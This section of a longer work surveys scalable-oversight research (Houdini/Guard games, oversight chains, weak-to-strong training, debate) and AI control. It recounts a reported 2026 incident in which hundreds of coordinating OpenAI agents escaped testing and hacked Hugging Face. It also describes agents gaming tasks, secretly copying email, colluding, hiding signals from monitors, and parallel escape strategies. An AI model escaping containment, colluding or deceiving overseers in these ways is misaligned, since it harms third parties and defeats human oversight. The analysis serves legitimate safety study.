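Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, varied the gap in ability between overseer and overseen more systematically than the other experiments in this section. ("Scalable oversight" is the usual name for methods by which a weaker overseer supervises a stronger system.) They had up to 14 language models play games in which one side, the Houdini, tries to get something past the other, the Guard. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Each model also got separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in every game, on the Elo scale, where a side rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven.

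| Game | What the Guard has to do | Who plays better as general ability rises | Estimated success against a system 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers have to identify the one secret killer among the players | Both, but Guards improve more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | Only the Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Say whether a working program contains a hidden fault | Both, but Houdinis improve more | 10.0% |
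| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a story told by a third model | Only the Guard | 9.4% |

The judge's 51.7% in Debate is barely better than chance, since a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. Debate looks about five times as safe as the other three games, but random play almost never wins those.

These percentages are estimates for a gap of 400 points, made by extending the fitted lines beyond the data. The models tested spanned only 274 points, with Arena ratings from 1,103 to 1,377. Extending a line this way can be badly wrong. For example, a straight line fitted to children's heights between the ages of five and ten would give a height of about 3.6 metres at fifty.

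Engels and colleagues expect such lines to bend eventually, and illustrate this with a simpler game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who starts can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11 and 16. Weak models play badly, and better ones improve steadily until they find this strategy, after which more intelligence doesn't help. If skill at escaping a particular box had a similar ceiling, a superintelligence would be no harder to contain than a less intelligent system that had already reached it. If skill at guarding levelled off first, overseers would do worse than the line predicts. The 400-point estimates assume that neither skill levels off.

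The line for hidden faults may already be misleading, because stronger models won more often as Houdini mainly by producing a working fault more often. The Guards caught working faults from strong models about as often as those from weak models. This advantage should stop growing once nearly every model can write a working fault, although future models may learn to hide faults better.

In Wargames, stronger Houdinis did no better than weaker ones. This result offers limited reassurance, because the models were playing a part as instructed, not really trying to escape, and the narrator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decided whether their plans worked. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that a model able to invent a plan in a role-play might not be able to carry it out. The game could also underestimate a model, because the narrator may fail to recognize a good plan.

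### Chains of overseers

An overseer too weak to check a much stronger model directly might be able to do it through a chain of models of intermediate strength. In this approach, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Their estimates for the four games already include such a chain wherever it would help.

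Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Let D be the total gap in general ability and n the number of equal steps. Let a be the advantage, in rating points, that the game gives a Guard over a Houdini of the same general ability. If a point of general ability is worth one point in the game to both sides, then

chance that the whole chain holds = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400))]ⁿ

The table applies this to a gap of 1,200 points.

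| Number of steps | No advantage to either side | Guard has a 400-point advantage | Guard has an 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 13% | 75% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 19% | 83% |
| 12 | under 0.001% | 14% | 81% |

When the game favours neither side, a chain lowers the chance of success, because each Guard will probably lose to its stronger opponent and several Guards have to win in a row. When the game gives the Guard an 800-point advantage, meaning that it beats an equally capable Houdini 99 times in 100, six steps raise the chance of success from 9% to 83%. Twelve steps do slightly worse than six because every step adds its own chance of failure. The weaker side needs a good starting position, as Nakamura had with his extra pawn, and a chain can then make it much more likely to succeed.

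An 83% chance of success would be unacceptable in most dangerous industries. Engels and colleagues mention that American regulators want the risk of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. Developers would also have to build a new chain, or extend the old one, for each new generation of AI, so the risk would accumulate.

The multiplication also assumes that failures at different steps are independent. They may not be, because a model that has fooled its overseer becomes the next overseer. If it wants its successor to share its aims, it could approve one that does, and each later model might look trustworthy to the model overseeing it.

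The games don't test a further difficulty. To continue the chain, the weaker party has to train the stronger one as well as watch it, because catching a bad model doesn't produce a good one to be the next Guard.

### Pupils who outdo their teachers

OpenAI researchers tested this kind of training in 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct answers and had it answer new questions. They then trained a large model on the small one's answers, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, which showed how well it could do with perfect teaching. Their measure of success is

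gap recovered = (pupil's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

If the teacher gets 60% right, the pupil 75%, and a perfectly taught pupil 90%, the pupil has recovered half the gap.

On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when taught by a much weaker model at the level of GPT-2. Also rewarding GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers raised this to nearly 80%. A pupil can do better than its teacher because it already knows a lot from its earlier training, so the teacher only has to show it what the task is. Similarly, a native French speaker who copies out a beginner's homework will probably correct some of the mistakes without noticing.

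The method worked much less well for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Companies train their chatbots on such preferences, so Burns and colleagues concluded that this kind of training would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They also point out that GPT-4 had learned from text written by people who could do these tasks. No such text exists for superhuman tasks, so a superhuman model's knowledge may be harder to bring out. A model that knows people very well might also imitate its human teachers' mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated GPT-2's.

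Later studies of different model sizes give some support to small steps between teacher and pupil. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that a model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, improved more with a teacher of its own size than with one of 1.5 billion. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), which concerns an earlier stage of training, weaker teachers helped their pupils with unfamiliar kinds of text and with later tasks. But every smaller teacher made the largest pupil, with 8 billion parameters, worse at predicting the kind of text it had trained on.

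A strong model trained by a weaker one can end up performing worse than the weaker model when the weaker model has to judge unfamiliar material. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested this with images degraded in 19 different ways, and the stronger model did worse than the weaker one in 11 of them. People overseeing a superintelligence would presumably have to judge a lot of work unlike any they had judged before.

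The most impressive gain since 2023 came from having AI do the research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two people spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best result recovered 23% of the performance gap between a teacher model with half a billion parameters and a student model with 4 billion. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. The best method Claude found also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on code. The second-best worked on mathematics but lowered performance on code.

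The success did not carry over to a much larger model. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that one of the leading methods improved Claude Sonnet 4 by half a point, which is within the noise. The researchers tried only that method and suspect they applied it badly. Some of the agents had also gamed the task, and the researchers had to find and disqualify those entries.

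The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, and a server scored each one against the true answers. Nobody overseeing a superintelligence would have that help. Without the true answers, the researchers could not have distinguished the method that recovered 97% from one that did nothing, or known that the second-best method had failed on code.

### Letting critics help the judge

An overseer who can't find a mistake may still recognise it when someone points it out. Debate relies on this, and in theory it could help a great deal if the debaters play well, but the first experiments were less encouraging. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that in 2022, short debates between people did not significantly help human judges answer questions about a long text. In 2023, debates between skilled people did help, but debates between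 copies of GPT-4 did not. In 2024, one team found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges who could not see the text, while another got mixed results when the judges had the same information as the debaters.

Part of the early success of debate probably came from debaters quoting text the judge hadn't read. Such quotes are useful, but people overseeing a superintelligence may have its whole plan in front of them and still not understand it.

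Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested that harder case in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). The judge saw a programming or logic problem and the stronger model's solution, and had to decide whether it was correct. In one version, only the stronger model argued for its solution. In the other, a second copy of that model also gave its opinion. The last column shows how much this critic improved the judge's score, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

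| Stronger model | Judge | Share of problems each solves alone | Change from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 |

The first two pairs have almost the same gap, but the critic helped a great deal in one and hardly at all in the other. The pair with by far the largest gap did as well as the first. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. A model that is better at solving a problem isn't necessarily better at marking it. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs can't establish a general rule. They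 also found that a single criticism gave almost all the benefit, and letting the two models reply to each other added nothing measurable.

The best kind of help may depend on how weak the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a cooperative method in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with the cooperative method, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A developer who chose debate because it worked when the judge was slightly weaker than the AI might therefore be using the wrong method by the time the judge was much weaker.

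### People as judges

Most of these studies use a small model in place of a person, but people and small models don't respond to debate in the same way. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for several experiments on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic airliners. They chose participants so that about half started with a false general belief about their subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers to a more specific question.

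Hearing both sides debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, though they were still wrong more than four times in ten. Among people who heard only one adviser, which might be arguing for either answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop small enough to be chance. When the researchers combined several people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

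Debate had less predictable effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three, as one would expect if the judges tended to make the same errors, since Condorcet's jury theorem assumes independent votes.

Mixing different models did help when the judges discussed their verdicts. The researchers had instructed some judges to start with a true belief and others with a false one. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in a correct minority switched to the majority's false belief 16.5% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority switched to the true one only 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. A company that used several copies of one trusted model to oversee a stronger one might get a confident majority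 for the wrong answer.

### When the system trains against its judge

A system trained on its overseer's verdicts has many chances to learn what the overseer will accept. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to judge its solutions. The judge never saw the correct answers and could solve only about 67% of the problems on its own. In the simplest version, the model was rewarded whenever the judge accepted its solution. The judge's approval kept rising, but after a while the share of correct answers began to fall.

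In another version, the same model also played a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The gain over training without a critic was small, but with the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling.

When the researchers then widened the gap by preventing the judge from reasoning at length, the model learned to exploit the judge much faster. Letting the model reply to the critic nearly restored the accuracy that the stronger judge had achieved with a critic alone. This is some of the best evidence that an overseer's helpers can make up for its weakness, though the experiment tested only one modest increase in the gap.

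The critic could also win for bad reasons. In early trials it wrote at great length and soon won almost every time, so the researchers limited it to at most 150 words. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments likewise lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to write less. But a length limit may prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training by default teaches the players to exploit the judge, unless developers restrict them.

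In one test, the researchers told the model to give wrong answers. Training overcame this instruction because correct answers were an easier way to win. As the researchers say, this is a mild stress test. A model that is only following an instruction to mislead has no reason to continue when another behavior earns more reward. A system with a goal of its own might give correct answers throughout training and wait until afterward to mislead.

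Developers don't yet seem to rely on these methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production. The methods are also unusually easy to test in mathematics, because the researchers could compare every solution with an answer key and see when accuracy began to fall. A developer without the key would have had only the judge's scores, which rose more in the run without a critic.

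## When the stronger party can be copied

In most of these experiments, the overseer faced one stronger system at a time. But a company that has trained an AI model can run as many copies of it as its computers allow. Training takes months, while starting another copy only requires loading the trained model onto another machine. Companies run many of these copies as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human help. According to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), about 1,200 agents were in contact with one another during less than a week of tests at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was presumably running more in total.

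### What copying changes

Confining one copy of an AI system does nothing to the others. Deleting every copy isn't enough either if somebody has saved the model file, so people can't simply confine the system until it dies, as the British did with Napoleon. The file also helps the overseers by making it less drastic to stop a system, since a developer can halt every copy for a week and then restart them all unchanged.

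Copying can also deprive guards of the time to learn from failed attempts. If a captive tries one way out at a time, with a 5% chance of success each time, guards who notice half its failures will probably stop it before it escapes. If a hundred copies each try a different way out at the same moment, the guards learn nothing until it is over, and the chance that at least one copy escapes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. With ten copies, the chance is 40%. But if all the copies try the same way out, they succeed or fail together, so the chance is still 5%.

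Copies gain most when they divide up the work and tell one another the results. If one agent needs a thousand hours on average to find a flaw, a thousand agents searching in different places need about one hour, and as soon as one posts the answer, they all have it. Copies don't automatically share what they learn. Either the developer has to retrain the model on what one copy found, or the copies need a way to leave each other messages.

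However, if a hundred attempts happen at once, guards who notice half of all failures will almost certainly notice at least one. Copying therefore increases both the chance that something gets out and the chance that people discover an attempt.

### The Hugging Face incident

Both things happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit software weaknesses. Some agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe activity of its kind the company has found from its models.

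OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, writes that OpenAI had meant to keep the 1,200 agents apart, but that the agents found a way to communicate and formed large teams, and about 700 joined the attack. Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους* gives the exact number as 688.

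The agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. At 20 seconds each, a person would need about 49 eight-hour days to read them all. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that the investigators used other AI agents to help examine the records, some of which were missing.

The table combines dates from Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Reuters relied partly on anonymous sources. OpenAI told Reuters that the article contained several inaccuracies but did not say what they were.

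| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 9 | An agent tries to break out of its test environment at OpenAI |
| 11 to 13 | The agents are active inside Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity in its own systems |
| About 20 | The two companies speak about it for the first time |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

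Hugging Face's own security team noticed the attack. In ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, co-founder Thomas Wolf recalls that the team first saw many simultaneous attempts. Some looked clumsy, but because there were so many, the team soon realised it was not facing an ordinary human attacker. The company tried to analyse the material with commercial AI models, but their safety restrictions blocked the analysis. It switched to an open model, which it could adapt and run on its own computers.

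One can read this as a failure of containment. OpenAI had the advantages of acting first, since it built the test environment, chose the tasks and owned the computers. Yet OpenAI took about ten days to notice that something was wrong, and by then Hugging Face had contained the break-in and the FBI knew about it. Stuart Russell said in November that the agents had also taken control of a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

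But OpenAI had left some of its defences unused. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The attack is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI's defences could have contained the agents if fully used. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, blames the company's culture and calls the attack a "predictable result".

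The incident also allows a more hopeful reading, because a weaker party, Hugging Face, detected the agents and stopped them within about two and a half days, before anyone had told it what the attacker was. IBTimes UK reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to the tests, and Wolf said they stole nothing critical. The company's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from five days of activity. A person taking one action a minute would have needed 37 working days to do as many.

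This success is only partly reassuring. The agents were trying to do well in a test, which did not require them to stay at large or stop anyone from shutting them down. It is also unclear whether any single agent was more intelligent than the people who stopped them. The agents' clearest advantages were numbers and speed, so the incident is better evidence about copying than about superior intelligence.

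People close to the incident disagree about how alarming it was. Cotra thinks it is "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, and she isn't sure there will be another warning. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in November that the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe was close to zero. Both figures are personal opinions that nobody could derive from the investigation, as Exame points out about Delangue's.

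Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have disclosed similar cases. In one of Anthropic's, a research model got into accounts unrelated to its test and then backed off on its own. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* also reports that by May METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

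Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to his complaint, the company told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly reported only 27. IBTimes UK cautions that the figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks and that no court has tested the claims. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem. Two days later it disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them.

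The complaint also describes the September escape that led OpenAI to pause training. It says the company detected the behaviour within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, so it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. If that is right, OpenAI had become much better at noticing escapes since July. An automatic stop would have cut the delay further without requiring anyone to understand what the agent was doing, although false alarms would interrupt legitimate work.

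### Setting AI to guard AI

Hugging Face's defenders and METR's investigators needed AI to understand what other AI systems had done. One proposal is to deliberately use strong AI to restrain other strong AI. The obvious worry is that the restraining AIs will side with the AI they are supposed to restrain.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can prevent this. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a limited job. One system might design a bridge, another look for faults in the design, and a third estimate the cost. In *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), he argues that systems need compatible aims and some way to coordinate if they are to deceive people together, and that the deception fails if one of them gives it away. People can make such deception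 harder by training the systems differently, giving them opposing tasks, limiting what they remember and keeping them from communicating.

A small calculation shows why variety matters. Suppose that *k* guards inspect a dangerous plan, and that each would independently keep quiet about it with probability *c*. Suppose also that there is a chance *r* that all of them share a flaw or an aim that keeps them all quiet. Then

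chance that nobody reports the plan = r + (1 − r)cᵏ

If *c* is 50% and the guards decide independently, all five guards keep quiet only 3% of the time. If *r* is 10%, that figure rises to 13%, and even fifty guards can't bring it below 10%. Varying the guards' training lowers *r*, but adding copies of the same guard doesn't.

The July incident isn't a fair test of Drexler's proposal because the agents had little reason to work against each other. They came from one company and had similar tasks, and OpenAI said that one internal research model was mainly responsible. The incident does show how hard it is to keep agents apart, which is one of his conditions.

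Research on markets is more troubling for him, because the agents in it have opposing interests. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which AI agents that were supposed to compete divided up a market or reduced competition without being told to.

Two rival agents can both earn more by selling less, without sending each other a message. Suppose each decides how many crates of fruit to sell, and the price per crate is 120 minus the total number of crates. If they compete, each sells 40 crates at a price of 40 and earns 1,600. If each sells only 30, the price rises to 60 and each earns 1,800. If one agent cheats by selling 45 while the other sells 30, it earns 2,025. But if the other then goes back to competing, the cheat earns 200 less in every later round, so the extra 225 isn't worth it if there are at least two more rounds.

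Even if people could keep some guards honest, a critic might object that guards strong enough to restrain a superintelligence could take over together. Tlaxcala helped Cortés defeat the Aztecs and then came under Spanish rule. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that setting AI systems against one another stops working once they can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. People would then be relying on distrust between systems that could predict each other far better than people could predict them.

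Drexler's best answer is that a guard can be very good at one task and have little power otherwise. A system that finds faults in bridge designs better than any human doesn't need a bank account or internet access. The kernel that checks proofs in Lean isn't intelligent at all. This approach works when people can define a narrow checking task, and less well when the plan being checked affects many things at once.

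Even narrow systems may have broad abilities as a group. Pierucci and colleagues build on work at Google DeepMind about a "patchwork" route to general AI, in which many specialised agents share tools and together can do what none could do alone. A collection of individually harmless guards could become dangerous in the same way. The danger would depend on the connections between them, which people can limit if they can do without the work those connections make possible.

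### Rules for groups of agents

*Institutional AI* proposes governing such groups with something like a legal system. Pierucci and colleagues think training alone can't guarantee good behaviour, for three reasons. A model may acquire goals that its developers didn't intend. It may treat its safety instructions as obstacles to those goals. And agents that behave well on their own may start to collude when they interact, which a test of any single agent would miss.

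The proposed remedy is a "governance graph", a formal map of what agents may do. It sets out who can act, what others can observe, which actions bring penalties, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. People and AI agents enforce it while the system is running, using rewards and penalties that are supposed to make obeying the rules in the agents' best interest.

In the fruit market, colluding earns each agent an extra 200 a round. If a monitor catches collusion 10% of the time, a fine of more than 2,000 makes colluding unprofitable. If the agents get better at hiding it and the monitor catches them only 1% of the time, the fine has to exceed 20,000, or about eleven rounds of profit. Pierucci and colleagues warn that agents may hide signals to one another in prices, timing or product descriptions, so the chance of catching them could well fall as they become more capable.

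A fine, like the market in Pinter's model, restrains only agents that care about profit. If training has given an agent some other, unidentified goal, as Pierucci and colleagues fear, the graph's designers won't know which penalties would deter it. Limits on what an agent can do, such as a payment system that rejects orders above a certain amount, don't have this problem.

The paper's case for the framework is mainly theoretical. A companion paper by the same group applies the framework to pricing agents, with the aim of stopping them from colluding at consumers' expense. Pricing is a convenient first case because economists can calculate the competitive price and measure how far the agents depart from it. Research agents are harder to assess because nobody can calculate what a group of them would have done if they had been honest.

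### Are copies a better team?

Whether people need such rules depends partly on how well groups of AI agents think. In an essay in *Science*, James Evans and colleagues argued that AI agents may become far more intelligent together than any of them is alone. The network scientist Petter Holme replied in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. In his summary of their argument, humans can together solve problems that no individual could, so AI agents that interact socially should be able to do the same.

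Holme thinks this leaves out the ways groups make their members stupider. His example is academic science, where each additional investment seems to produce less. He suggests that humanity's collective intelligence and collective stupidity may now roughly cancel out, in which case AI agents that learned from us might get stuck where we are. He doesn't claim to know this, and he would prefer people to stop arguing from comparisons with human society, including his own.

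The July incident is some evidence for Evans's side. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the agents pursued goals they could not have achieved individually. They organised themselves rather like the chess players who gathered around Irina Krush's tree of variations. They posted their progress and failures, and new arrivals took up whatever work was open. One agent, called PHASEONE, began to coordinate the others although nobody had assigned it that job.

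They also seem to have avoided the free-riding that weakens many human coalitions. Cotra writes that some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn something, often after peer pressure, and several volunteers ended their runs early. According to Newsbeast, many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside the test, but with very few exceptions they took part anyway. In a conspiracy of 700 people, someone would probably have told the authorities.

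This may be partly because the agents were so alike. Each minister in the earlier example had to guess whether his colleagues would act, but an agent whose colleagues run on the same model has a good idea of what they will do. Pierucci and colleagues also cite evidence that larger models have more consistent preferences, which would make copies of them more likely to agree. But METR found that the agents that began communicating had been given an impossible task by mistake, and people in that position might also start discussing it with each other.

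Copies of an agent share its mistakes as well as its aims. Pierucci and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent learned to play a video game where a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the right and ignored it. A thousand copies of that agent would make the same mistake, and talking to one another wouldn't help, because they would all agree about where to go.

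A weaker party can study one copy of a model in private and learn how all the others will behave. If the model misbehaves in one situation in a thousand, a developer who tries 3,000 situations at random has a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once. This method fails if the model can detect that it is being tested, or if the situations that matter are too unusual for anyone to think of.

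Shared mistakes do more harm to guards than to captives. If every guard overlooks a window, any captive who notices it can climb out, whereas captives who all overlook the window can still leave by the door. A company that watches a strong model with many copies of a single guard may therefore get much less protection than one would expect from the number of copies, because they are likely to overlook the same things.

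Using guards from different developers should help, though less than one might expect, because companies train their models on much of the same text. A developer would also have to let a competitor's model inspect its unreleased research, which usually includes the most capable models. In July, OpenAI's agents mostly ran on an unreleased model of this kind.
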